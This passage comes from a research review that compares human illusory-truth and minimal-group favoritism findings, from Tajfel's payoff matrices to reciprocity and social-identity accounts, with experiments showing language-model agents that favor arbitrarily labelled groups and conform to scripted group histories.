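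Even this resemblance is imperfect. Hasher and colleagues' students waited two weeks between sessions, and Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.25 in studies with delays of more than a week. After such a delay, a person may process a statement easily without remembering where she saw it, so she can readily mistake that ease for a sign of truth. A model in a single conversation still has access to the earlier copy. When the conversation ends, it loses both the copy and any ease that came from it.

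Repetition in a model's training data is more like the repetition a person meets over a lifetime of reading. *CogBias* (2026) compares the illusory truth effect with earlier evidence that models can be very confident about wrong information that appears often in their training data. The outcome is similar, but the cause may be simpler, because a model can repeat a common myth without mistaking ease of processing for truth. Models learn facts largely from statements repeated in their training text, and they can learn errors in the same way.

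If familiarity explains why models favor machine-written pitches, that familiarity must come from training. Laurito and colleagues showed a model two descriptions of the same item, once each, and nothing earlier in the prompt had made machine style more familiar than human style. A model could therefore be unaffected by repeated statements, as GPT-5-nano was, and still prefer machine style.

The two kinds of familiarity may combine during a long task. As a model's context fills with its own writing, and perhaps with text from other models, that style becomes more predictable to it. Researchers could test whether this affects the model's choice between the same two pitches by first having it read many pages of either human or machine prose on unrelated subjects.

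Unkelbach's experiment suggests a way to test whether models learn to treat familiarity as a sign of truth or falsehood. Researchers could train one copy of a model on text in which the most frequently repeated claims are true and another on text in which they are false. Both copies would then rate the truth of new claims, some of them repeated in the prompt. If repetition raised truth ratings in the first copy and lowered them in the second, the models would have learned to use familiarity as a cue, as people seem to. The training text would have to exclude explicit statements that repeated claims are true or false, since a model could then just follow that rule.

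### What small models can show about larger ones

Tests of small language models show that repetition can raise a model's truth ratings, but doesn't in every model. They don't show whether the effect grows or shrinks with size, because the four models came from four different companies and also differ in training, and any of these differences could explain the results. GPT-3 showed the effect and GPT-5-nano did not, but the tests were also different, so this is poor evidence that newer models no longer show it.

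Frontier models have also learned far more trivia. If a model already rates "spiders have eight legs" as certainly true, repetition can do little to change its rating, much as it has less effect on people when a statement is very implausible. This may be why GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change. A fair test of a frontier model would use claims it could not have learned, such as the length of a river in an invented country. Bouleimen and colleagues also recommend invented statements, because a model's training data may include statements similar to the existing ones.

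Reasoning in writing before answering could change the result in either direction, since a model might discount a claim because it has appeared five times, or might treat the repetition as evidence. Bouleimen and colleagues tried one small reasoning model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, but left it out because its answers ran past the length limit.

Evidence on related questions is mixed. Bouleimen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4o largely resisted repeated false information, and a 2025 study in which GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion. A discussion contains arguments as well as repetition, so GPT-5 may have been responding to the arguments. Testing several sizes of one model family on invented claims, with and without written reasoning, would give a clearer answer.

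## Favoritism between arbitrary groups of people

Familiar wording can't explain why an LLM judge changes its score when only the author label changes. The closest human parallel is favoritism between minimal groups, which are formed on arbitrary grounds. People favor their own group, though usually only slightly, and psychologists still disagree about why.

In the 1950s, Muzafer Sherif showed at boys' summer camps that competition for prizes makes groups hostile, and he traced such hostility to conflicts of interest. Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know whether groups need any conflict to become hostile. According to *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research* (Otten, 2016), Tajfel planned to start with groups that meant almost nothing and add features until people began to discriminate, but they discriminated from the start.

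### The Bristol schoolboys

Tajfel described the first experiments in the 1970 *Scientific American* article *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*. Sixty-four boys aged 14 and 15 took part, eight at a time. They guessed how many dots appeared on a screen, and the experimenters then told each boy privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", though they had assigned these labels at random. In a second experiment, the pretext for the groups was whether a boy preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky.

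Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* notes that the boys went to the same school and already knew one another. But no boy knew who else was in his group, so he couldn't use the task to reward his friends. Each boy worked alone in a cubicle and divided money between two other boys, identified only by a code number and a group. He could never give money to himself, but at the end he received whatever the others had given him.

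### What one payoff matrix shows

Each page of a boy's booklet contained a *matrix*, a row of paired payments from which he chose one pair. Brown (2011), in *Prejudice*, reproduces a matrix with thirteen pairs, running from 7 points for one boy and 1 for the other up to 19 and 25. Suppose the first number in each pair goes to a member of the chooser's own group. Each step along the row then adds one point for that boy and two for the boy in the other group. After k steps:

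in-group payment = 7 + k

out-group payment = 1 + 2k

in-group lead = 6 − k

total = 8 + 3k

| In-group member | Out-group member | In-group lead | Total | Aim it serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1 | +6 | 8 | Maximum difference |
| 12 | 11 | +1 | 23 | A compromise between fairness and maximum difference |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 | Fairness |
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 | In-group profit and joint profit |

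A boy who wanted the most for his own group should have picked 19 points for the in-group member and 25 for the out-group member, which also takes the most money from the experimenters. The average choice fell between 12/11 and 13/13. The in-group member therefore got 6 or 7 points less than he could have, but no less than the other boy.

The average is very close to plain fairness, although people often cite this result as proof that the boys gave up money to beat the other group. If one boy in twelve had chosen 7/1 and the rest 13/13, the average would fall exactly halfway between 12/11 and 13/13, so the average alone doesn't show that a typical boy gave up any money to put his group ahead.

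To separate the motives, the experimenters also presented the matrix with the two groups swapped. The pair that gives the in-group member 25 and the other boy 19 now offers the largest in-group payment, the largest lead and the largest total. A boy who cares only about his group's profit would choose the end with the large numbers in both versions. One who cares only about the lead would choose 7/1 in the original and 25/19 in the swapped version, and one who cares only about fairness would choose 13/13 in both. Using comparisons like these, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues found in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971) that maximum difference had the clearest influence on choices. In-group profit also mattered, while joint profit had no significant effect. Critics later objected that the matrices did not measure these strategies independently, but Otten reports that researchers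 replicated the initial findings with improved matrices.

Another matrix is better evidence of simple favoritism. Its options ranged from 18 points for the in-group member and 5 for the out-group member to 5 and 18, and every pair added up to 23. More than 70% of the boys favored their own group, and the average choice was between 14/9 and 13/10. This matrix can't show whether they wanted more points for their own group or a bigger lead over the other group, because the 18/5 pair maximizes both.

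The boys treated two members of the same group about equally, according to a textbook chapter by Lumen Learning. But they were less generous when both recipients belonged to the other group. They chose pairs whose total was further from the largest possible than they did for two members of their own group, although being generous would have taken nothing from their own group.

### Groups formed openly at random

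A boy who learns that others share his taste for Klee might favor them because they seem similar to him. In 1973, Michael Billig and Tajfel removed this explanation by telling participants that the groups were random. Participants still favored their own group. The experimenters told other participants that they resembled some of the recipients, but did not divide them into groups. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, report that random groups affected choices more than this similarity did.

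In *A Comparison of Minimal Group Induction Procedures*, Pinter and Greenwald (2011) compared several ways of forming groups. People who knew their groups had been assigned at random showed about as much favoritism in payments and ratings as people who thought their group shared their taste in art.

### Social identity and self-esteem

Tajfel and John Turner explained the results with *social identity theory*. People want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to. A group looks good only in comparison with other groups, and in these experiments the groups could be compared only by money. A participant who gives her group more money than the other makes it, and therefore herself, look better. This would explain why someone might prefer 12/11 to 19/25.

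The theory predicts more favoritism against a group that is a natural rival. Turner and Rupert Brown tested this with children who divided payments between their own group and another. The other group's performance was a relevant comparison with their own for only some of the children. These children were less fair and favored their own group more, even though the relevance of the comparison did not affect how much money they could earn. On some other measures, children discriminated more against the relevant group only when rewards were high, and discriminated less against it when rewards were low.

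Tests of the claims about self-esteem have had mixed results. In 1980, Penelope Oakes and Turner found higher self-esteem in people who had just filled in the matrices than in people who had read a newspaper article. But filling in the matrices also reminds people of their group, which might raise self-esteem even without discrimination.

If people discriminate to repair their self-esteem, those with low self-esteem should do it most. In earlier work described by Rivera (2024), more studies supported the idea that favoritism raises self-esteem than the idea that low self-esteem causes favoritism. A 2000 meta-analysis of 34 studies found that people with high self-esteem showed more favoritism. Defenders of the theory reply that researchers mostly measured how people feel about themselves in general, when they should have measured how people feel about themselves as group members. This objection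 is reasonable, but the claim that low self-esteem causes favoritism still has little direct support.

### Expecting favors from one's own group

The boys could pay one another but not themselves. If each boy expected his own group to favor him, he might have favored them in return. Rabbie, Schot and Visser (1989) argued in *Social identity theory* that the boys acted out of economic self-interest and that their behavior had nothing to do with a positive identity.

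Participants could gain nothing by favoring their own group, because choices were anonymous and nobody could respond to them. Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993), in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, accept this but argue that the situation looks so much like an exchange of favors that people use a strategy that cannot work there.

Jacob Rabbie and Murray Horwitz had found an early hint of this in 1969. They divided Dutch schoolchildren who didn't know one another into a green and a blue group. The children rated their own group more favorably than the other if a coin toss had decided which group would get transistor radios, but not if they shared only a color. A larger follow-up found some favoritism from the color alone, so the first experiment was probably too small to detect it.

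Rabbie and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a 1989 experiment by varying where participants' money came from, as described in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* (Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues, 2016). Some participants would receive money only from their own group, some only from the other group, and some from both. People gave most to whichever group they depended on, so those who depended only on the other group favored it over their own. In Karp and colleagues' experiment, favoritism disappeared when participants received a fixed sum from the experimenter.

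Yamagishi and Mifune (2009), in *Social exchange and solidarity*, kept the payments the same and changed only what the partner knew. They divided 133 Japanese students into Klee and Kandinsky groups, and each student played six rounds with different partners. In every round, both players got 100 yen (about a dollar) and decided how much to give away. The experimenters doubled each gift, so a player's earnings were:

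earnings = 100 − amount given + 2 × amount received

If both players gave everything, each earned 200 yen, but a player earned more by keeping her own 100 yen, whatever her partner did. In some rounds, both players knew each other's group. In others, the student knew her partner's group but the partner didn't know hers, so she had no reason to expect special treatment from a member of her own group.

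When both players knew, men gave about 13 yen more to their own group than to the other, and women gave 10 yen more. When the partner didn't know, women gave both groups exactly the same amount on average, while men still favored their own group, but less strongly. Everyone had stopped expecting better treatment from their own group, so that expectation can't explain the men's remaining favoritism.

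Yamagishi and Mifune suggest that men evolved to form coalitions against other men, and they used single-sex groups to bring this out. But in an experiment by Lowell Gaertner and Chester Insko, men favored their group only when they depended on others for money, while women favored theirs either way. The two experiments differ in many ways, so both results could be right, but together they only weakly support any theory about the sexes. They do show that removing the expectation of favors doesn't remove favoritism in everyone.

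The reciprocity account also does not easily explain maximum difference. Someone who hopes for favors from her group should give its members as much as possible, which means choosing 19/25 in the first matrix. Giving them less to put them further ahead of the other group makes little sense if she expects favors in return.

Toshio Yamagishi's later version of the account is harder to refute. According to this version, people favor their own group by default to protect their reputation, because being thought selfish by the group can do them serious harm. They stop when something makes it obvious that their reputation isn't at risk. This could explain why people favor their group even in an anonymous experiment, but it is hard to predict which cues will be obvious enough to stop them.

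It may be impossible to completely separate group membership from expectations of reciprocity. Durrheim and colleagues describe a study by Michael Platow and colleagues in which putting people into minimal groups was enough to make them feel that they depended on one another. Makimura and Yamagishi repeated Karp and colleagues' test with groups whose members had interacted, and the results fit neither account (*On-going group interactions, ingroup favoritism, and reward allocation experiment*). Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues still call the role of expected cooperation elusive (*Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*).

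### Learned norms and the experimenter's expectations

Before he developed social identity theory, Tajfel's explanation was simpler. He thought people bring norms from ordinary life, such as team loyalty and fairness, into unfamiliar situations. The boys' choices looked like a compromise between these two norms. Critics found this uninformative, because one can propose a norm to fit almost any result.

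An explanation based on norms can be tested if experimenters can change the norm. Pechar and Kranton (2016) reviewed decades of minimal group experiments in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination*. According to *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, the review found that reminding people of loyalty or competition increased favoritism, and emphasizing equality reduced it. These effects are among the more consistent in the literature. They show that norms influence favoritism, but people who want their group to look good could respond to the same reminders.

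In Pinter and Greenwald's comparison, participants who only imagined being assigned to a group showed about as much favoritism in their payments and ratings as those who were really assigned to one. An imaginary group seems unlikely to do much for anyone's self-esteem. People may instead work out how a group member is supposed to behave and act that way, although vividly imagining a group might also produce some real attachment to it.

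A related objection is that participants were just doing what they thought the experimenter wanted, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. The booklets mentioned little except group membership, so a boy might have concluded that he should use it. Tajfel and Turner replied that the experimenters could not study groups without mentioning them. In interviews afterwards, only a few participants had guessed the hypothesis, and they did not always act in line with it.

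Interviews can't rule out a demand effect, since people may follow a hint without being able to report it. Tajfel's other reply is more persuasive. He argued that the booklets could just as well have suggested fairness, or taking as much money as possible from the experimenters. If a slight hint leads people to favor their own group instead, the objection still has to explain why they read the hint that way. A learned norm would explain it, so the demand objection is largely a version of the norm account.

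Norms should also vary between societies. Americans showed more minimal-group favoritism than Japanese participants in a 2014 study, although a difference in self-esteem explained part of the gap. In 2025, Rima-Maria Rahal and a colleague found favoritism in all 20 countries they studied, but to different degrees. Favoritism is therefore not limited to the Western students who took part in most earlier experiments. Its presence in all 20 countries could reflect a motive that all people share, or a norm of loyalty that every society teaches.

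### Assuming that the group resembles oneself

Most people think well of themselves. If a woman knows nothing about her new group except that she is in it, she may use herself as the best evidence of what the other members are like. She then expects them to be as honest and sensible as she is, but she has no such evidence about the other group. This *self-projection* account of favoritism doesn't require any wish to beat the other group.

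Cadinu and Rothbart, in *Self-Anchoring and Differentiation Processes In the Minimal Group Paradigm*, developed the idea in three experiments. They told people about the traits of one minimal group and asked them to estimate the same traits in the other. They compared people who belonged to a group with people who did not, so that they could separate projection from a general tendency to assume that two groups must be opposites.

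Ruth van Veelen and colleagues found more direct support. When people knew nothing about their new group, those who projected more of their own traits onto it also identified with it more. When the experimenters gave people a stereotype of the group, identification depended more on how far they applied that stereotype to themselves. Projection therefore seems to matter most when people know nothing about the group.

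People may not need to belong to a group to favor it. Pinter and Greenwald had some people memorize the names of one group's members without joining the group. These people favored the group about as much as real members did in payments and ratings, and associated it with pleasant things even more strongly. Pinter and Greenwald suggest that studying the names links the group to the self. Mere exposure could also explain the result, since people had repeatedly seen the names of only one group. If so, some apparent group favoritism is a preference for the familiar.

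Farsides (1996), in *Self-esteem, social comparison and discrimination*, asked people to think aloud as they made their choices in this kind of experiment and concluded that none of the theories could explain the variety of strategies they used. He also found that dividing people into groups was not enough by itself to produce discrimination. Different people may favor their group for different reasons, and some don't favor it at all.

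### The size of the effect

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled experiments in which people could give something up to benefit someone else. People cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by 0.32 standard deviations. This means a typical choice toward a member of one's own group was more generous than about 63% of choices toward outsiders. The figure covers both minimal groups and natural ones, such as nationalities.

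When people's outcomes depended on one another, the effect was 0.42. It was 0.19 in situations such as the *dictator game*, where one person divides a sum and the other can only accept it. Favoritism was also stronger when both people knew each other's group, and when they chose at the same time rather than in turn. The reciprocity account predicts all these differences, but it doesn't easily explain why some favoritism remained in dictator games. Concern for reputation might explain it if the recipients knew which group the giver belonged to.

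The effects of status and group size are less certain. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report conflicting results on whether high-status groups discriminate more than low-status ones. Kubota and Yoshida (1995), in *Intergroup discriminations and attitudinal similarity in majority and minority groups*, formed groups by drawing lots. In their first study, the smaller group favored its own members and the larger one did not.

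### When favoritism costs the chooser something

The boys Tajfel studied had no personal stake in their choices, because they couldn't receive any of the money they divided. In a study published in 1978, Turner had people divide money or points between themselves and an anonymous partner. They kept relatively less for themselves when the partner was in their own minimal group. Sharing a group name made them somewhat less selfish, though this doesn't mean that they put the group ahead of themselves.

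Other experiments show the same ranking. Otten describes studies by Shelly Harvey and Richard Bourhis, based on Monopoly, in which people divided play money between themselves, their own group and another group. They gave themselves the most and then favored their own group with the rest, though the stake was small. In Yamagishi and Mifune's experiment, the yen were real and players kept whatever they didn't give away. But players who favored their own group might have expected to get the money back.

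Brent Simpson removed that expectation by letting one player choose after seeing what the other had done. The game ended once the second player had shared or kept the larger amount, so generosity could not bring anything in return. People still treated members of their own group better. Yamagishi and Mifune answered with a dictator game, in which favoritism disappeared if the recipient didn't know the giver's group. Second players in Simpson's game may therefore have favored their own group to protect their reputations.

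In 2009, the economists Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li ran minimal-group experiments with real money. When people divided tokens between two others who belonged to the same group, they split them almost equally, whether or not it was their own group. When the two came from different groups, people gave more to the member of their own, and the gap seemed to widen over five rounds. In games where their own earnings were also at stake, people were more charitable toward members of their group, envied them less, and were more forgiving when those members treated them badly. This forgiveness is hard to explain as a simple exchange of favors, since people who rely on reciprocity should object when a member of their group breaks the rules.

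### Sharing out harms instead of benefits

People can favor their own group without being hostile toward another. Balliet and colleagues concluded that the gap in cooperation comes from people treating their own group better, not from treating outsiders worse. Yamagishi and Mifune could check this directly because some partners had no known group. Students gave about as much to members of the other group as to these partners, and more to members of their own group.

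Favoritism also seems to weaken when people share out something unpleasant. Otten reports that minimal groups reliably affect how people divide benefits and rate good traits, but don't reliably affect how they hand out punishments or rate bad traits. Norms could explain this easily, since many people accept loyalty as a reason to help someone but not as a reason to hurt someone else.

The evidence for this difference has become less clear. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues note that only a few studies confirm it and others do not find it. The boys in Tajfel and colleagues' original experiments favored their own group when distributing penalties as well as rewards. In a more recent experiment with groups of three, some people chose an option that reduced the other group's earnings even though they could have helped both groups at no extra cost.

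### Predictions for a subject with nothing to gain

The explanations make different predictions for a subject that has no self-esteem to protect and cannot benefit later from its choices. People rarely meet both conditions, because they keep their self-image and social habits even in an anonymous experiment.

| Explanation | What such a subject should do | What to vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social identity | Show no favoritism | Making the other group a closer rival should change nothing |
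| Expected reciprocity | Show no favoritism, unless it has a habit from situations where favors were returned | Hiding the subject's group from its partner should remove the habit |
| Learned norms | Follow whichever norm it has learned for such situations | A reminder of loyalty should increase favoritism, and one of fairness should reduce it |
| Experimenter demand | Show favoritism if it infers that the experimenter expects it | Disguising the purpose should remove favoritism |
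| Self-projection | Show favoritism if it describes itself favorably and assumes that its group is similar | A less favorable self-description should weaken favoritism |

If such a subject showed no favoritism, the result would fit both social identity and reciprocity, but also a learned norm of fairness. Favoritism would be more informative because it would show that neither self-esteem nor a later payoff is necessary for it.

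The matrix that runs from 7/1 to 19/25 could then help narrow down the cause. A subject that thinks well of its group because it projects its own qualities onto the group has reason to choose 19/25, which gives its group the most. Choosing 7/1 would give its group less in order to put it ahead of the other group. If self-esteem can't explain that choice, the most likely cause would be a learned rule that groups are supposed to compete, or a guess that the experimenter wanted them to.

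## Favoritism between arbitrary groups of language-model agents

A language model in a minimal-group experiment has almost nothing to gain, since it can't spend the points it keeps. Many models still favor a group with an arbitrary name. Their favoritism is strong when they don't have to give up points, and much weaker when they could keep the points themselves, unless they have seen the group's members favor one another.

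### "We" and "they" in generated text

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". Each model wrote 2,000 sentences, and a separate program classified them as positive, neutral or negative. Among the 56 models that received only the opening phrase, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In human-written web text of the kind used to train models, the figures were 68% and 70%.

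The bias seems to come largely from the training text. When the researchers trained some of the models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats, the figures rose from 86% and 83% to 361% and 550%. When they removed the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the posts, a small GPT-2 model trained on the rest showed about as much bias as before the extra training, or less. Models that developers had trained on human preferences also tended to be less biased.

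This is weaker evidence of favoritism than a choice between two recipients would be. A model that continues "We are" is predicting what some writer would say next, and "we" means the writer's group. The model doesn't belong to any group in the test, and nobody gains or loses from its sentence. Companies and clubs also publish many flattering descriptions of themselves online, which would make "We are" sentences positive even if their writers had nothing against outsiders.

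### A simulated community with visible labels

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, split the 20 agents in each simulation evenly between two groups, called Kappa and Tilon. The agents were copies of one model, each with its own personality and record of events. On each of 500 turns, the program paired an agent with a random partner, and the agent chose one of six actions, such as complimenting, cooperating with or criticizing the partner. The actions raised or lowered trust scores, which ran from 0 to 1.

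Lee ran the simulation with six small open models. When the prompts hid the partner's group, agents trusted both groups about equally. When the prompts showed it, agents trusted their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100 depending on the model. They gave outsiders fewer compliments or offers of cooperation and more neutral responses, but did not criticize or gossip more often.

Falcon's agents had an average trust of 0.67 within groups whether or not the labels were visible, but trust between groups fell to 0.62 when they were. The agents therefore showed favoritism by trusting the other group less, whereas the Japanese students in Yamagishi and Mifune's experiment gave extra to their own group.

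If conflicts of interest cause hostility, as Sherif theorized, scarcity should increase favoritism. In another version of the simulation, each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its turns. Favoritism did not grow significantly in any model, and Qwen3's fell from 0.100 to 0.062. But the limit only restricted how often each agent could be generous. Unlike the boys at Sherif's camps, the groups were not competing for a prize.

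The simulation also can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of experience. Each prompt included the agent's current trust scores, so a slight preference for Kappas in the early turns gave the agent a reason to prefer Kappas later.

### Separating the label from the history

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) designed an experiment to measure the two effects separately. Eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and knew one another only by codes such as A7. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent had a log of what it had given and received, and of which group everyone belonged to.

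After the ten rounds, each agent made a series of separate decisions about how to divide ten points between two candidates, with no memory of its other decisions. Chen varied whether the agent could see its log and whether the candidates had group labels. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

The decisions came in two versions. In the costless task, the agent had to give all ten points away, and the prompt included the sentence "you receive nothing either way". In the stake task, it could keep as many points as it liked. Three quantities summarize the results:

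favoritism = points to own group's member − points to other group's member

cue effect = favoritism with labels but no history − favoritism with neither

history effect = favoritism with labels and a history − favoritism with labels but no history

The cue effect is the closest match to Tajfel's result, because the boys in his experiment had never seen how the others divided money. The history effect shows how much ten rounds of experience add to the effect of the label.

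### What a stake changes

These are the two effects for nine of the eighteen models, in points out of ten:

| Model | Cue effect, costless | Cue effect, stake | History effect, costless | History effect, stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | −1.26 | 0.01 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
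| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When gpt-5.6-terra could not keep any points for itself, the label alone led it to give its own group about 98% of them. The boys Tajfel studied gave their own group about 59% when they divided a fixed total of 23 points. When gpt-5.6-terra could keep points, its cue effect fell from 9.57 points to 2.25. Without that option, twelve of the OpenAI models had a cue effect above 3 points. Adding it reduced the effect in all twelve, from a median of about 6 points to about 2.

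For gpt-5.6-terra, the history effect instead rose, from 0.43 points without a stake to 7.75 points with one. Without a stake, the label alone had brought favoritism close to the maximum of 10, so history could add almost nothing. With a stake, the label had a smaller effect, which left room for history to add more. The two effects add up to 10 points in both tasks, so the stake reduced favoritism only in agents that had no history.

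Some of these changes in favoritism are changes in generosity. Without a history, agents in most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, but with a history they kept at most 2.8. Suppose an agent gives three points to its own group and keeps the rest, then after ten rounds gives its group all ten. Its favoritism has risen from 3 to 10 points, although it gave outsiders nothing either time.

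A stake may therefore reduce the label's influence less than the drop in the cue effect suggests. In a test of the prompt's wording, agents that could keep points kept about four. The cue effect was still about 2.6, which implies that an agent gave roughly 4.3 points to its own group and 1.7 to the other, or 72% of what it gave away to its own group, although Chen describes the split as almost even. In the task without a stake, gpt-4.1-mini's cue effect of 6.23 means that its own group got about 81%.

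In the same test, agents given the original costless prompt gave all ten points to one candidate more than half the time. Without the sentence "you receive nothing either way", they did so only a quarter of the time, although the choice was the same.

A longer history had more influence. Chen varied the number of rounds from 0 to 20 and found that gpt-5.6-terra reached its maximum partiality after two rounds, while gpt-4.1 and o3 were still becoming more partial after ten.

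### Histories written by the experimenter

In the ten live rounds, most groups favored themselves, so an agent's history usually showed this favoritism. To find out whether agents had become attached to their group or were copying its behavior, Chen replaced the live rounds with scripted ones. In the *polarized* script, each group favored itself. In the *egalitarian* script, everyone split the points evenly. In the *counter-norm* script, the agent's own group favored the other group.

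In another script, the candidates behaved unlike their groups. Both groups generally favored their own members, but the candidate from the agent's group had always been stingy toward the agent, and the one from the other group had always been generous. In all these tests, the agent could keep points and the candidates had no labels, though the agent could look them up in its log.

| Model | Polarized | Egalitarian | Counter-norm | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
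| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

None of the eighteen models favored its own group by more than 1.6 points after the egalitarian script, and all favored the other group after the counter-norm script. A fixed preference for one's own group can't explain that reversal.

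The models differed more when the group's behavior conflicted with an individual's. The eleven stronger OpenAI models favored the generous outsider, but the four smallest still favored the stingy member of their own group. When the candidates had visible labels, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4o also slightly favored the member of their own group, so a label can partly override what an agent knows about a person.

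Chen concludes that agents conform to what they have seen their group do. But the candidates were partners from each agent's own log, so agents may also have been rewarding individuals for past generosity. Members of an agent's group have been generous to it when the group favors itself and stingy when the group favors the other side. An agent that ignored groups and rewarded whoever had treated it well could therefore produce much the same results.

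Two further scripts help to separate these possibilities. One showed the agent only its own past choices, in which it had favored its group. Thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models still favored their group by 4.5 to 8.2 points. They seem to have been continuing a pattern, since the script didn't show anyone treating them well or badly that they could repay. The other script showed only what everyone else had done. Most models showed favoritism there too, which fits both conformity and repayment.

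### Strangers and new names

Repayment can't directly explain how agents treat strangers. In one test, the last line of the log was a notice that two newcomers had joined, one in each group, and that neither had interacted with anyone yet. Thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models favored the newcomer with their own group's label more than they would have without a history. For gpt-4.1-mini, history increased own-group favoritism by 3.5 points when the partners were strangers, nearly as much as the 3.8 points when they were familiar.

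Agents also favored familiar members of their own group when the candidates had no labels. They may have just remembered that A7 was a Blue, rather than formed a lasting bias that no longer needed the label. To test this, Chen gave the same candidates new names that appeared nowhere in the log. When the candidates had no labels, the new names reduced favoritism to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, and from 6.58 to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5. The new names made little or no difference when the candidates were labeled.

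An agent therefore treats individuals it knows based partly on their own records, but treats strangers based on their group label. It judges a label by how it has seen the groups behave.

### Models that split evenly

Three of the newest models showed almost no favoritism in the live experiment. gpt-6-astra gave each candidate five points in 590 of 592 replies during the live rounds and the decisions that followed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also split the points evenly from the start. Without scripted histories, the experiment would have suggested that these models are immune to favoritism.

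gpt-6-astra and Sonnet 5.5 split evenly in the live rounds, but they favored their own group by more than 5 points after scripts showed them each group favoring itself. All the agents in a live society were copies of the same model, so they all split evenly in the first round, and seeing a log of those even splits kept them fair in later rounds. In a society of mixed models, they might behave differently if agents from another model favored their own group first.

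Chen calls gpt-6-astra "a pure conformist", but repayment explains its results at least as well. The model favored its group by only 0.2 points when it saw just its own past choices, so it wasn't continuing its own pattern. When its group's behavior conflicted with individual records, it gave the generous outsider 7.5 points more than the stingy insider. A model that only conformed to the group would have favored the insider. Researchers could test whether gpt-6-astra follows group norms by giving it a polarized script and then having it choose between two labeled strangers.

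Claude Opus 5.5 fits neither account well. It favored the other group by 3.2 points after the counter-norm script but its own group by only 0.8 points after the polarized script, so it copied generosity toward outsiders much more readily than favoritism toward insiders. Training against unfair treatment could have produced this difference, but the experiment did not test that.

### Betrayal, disgrace and a chance to leave

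If agents follow their group's norms, signs that the norms have changed should affect how they treat the whole group, while one member's conduct should affect only how they treat that member. Chen tested these predictions by adding scripted events after the ten live rounds.

In one series of events, two members of the agent's own group turned on it for five rounds while the rest went along with it. Afterwards, agents from 13 of the 15 OpenAI models kept eight or nine of their ten points and didn't start giving more to the other group. Chen then compared three ways of repairing the damage. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal, gpt-5.6-terra favored its group by 2.3 points if nothing had been done, 6.1 if the offenders had apologized, 6.9 if they had returned the points and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them.

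A reprimand clearly states the group's norms, so this result fits conformity. But the agent also learns from the reprimand that most members are now on its side, which would matter just as much to an agent that expected favors from them.

The prediction about individual members mostly held. When the log showed that a member of the agent's group had cheated, most models gave the cheater nothing but treated other members about as before when dividing points. In 14 of the 15 models, nearly all agents also gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly, which resembles people's embarrassment about a disgraced teammate.

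Chen expected agents to become more generous to the group as a whole after a member won a prize and shared it with the group, but the sharing made almost no difference. Chen attributes this to agents learning a norm from repeated behavior rather than from a single act. This explanation is plausible, since the agents had already seen ten rounds, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result.

Chen also set up three groups with unequal wealth and let agents change groups for free. According to social identity theory, members of a poor group should try to join a richer one when they can. Of 2,304 offers, agents from eight of the OpenAI models accepted none, and agents from six others accepted at most a tenth. Their usual reason for staying was that their group's members had treated them well. Agents were more likely to move when the richest other group invited them, but this was mainly true of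 weaker models. Agents from gpt-4o accepted 93% of the time, while agents from gpt-5.4 almost never did.

Agents that stayed in their group had no lasting preference for its label. The script then moved them to other groups anyway, and when they later chose between two strangers, agents in 14 of the 15 models favored the one with their new group's label over the one with their old group's.

### How much depends on wording

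Chen repeated both tasks with four versions of the prompt: the original, one in plain prose, a compressed list of facts, and one that replaced "group" with "team". In the costless task, the cue effect typically varied by 3 to 5 points between versions. The word "team" alone made gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.6-terra give everything to their own side.

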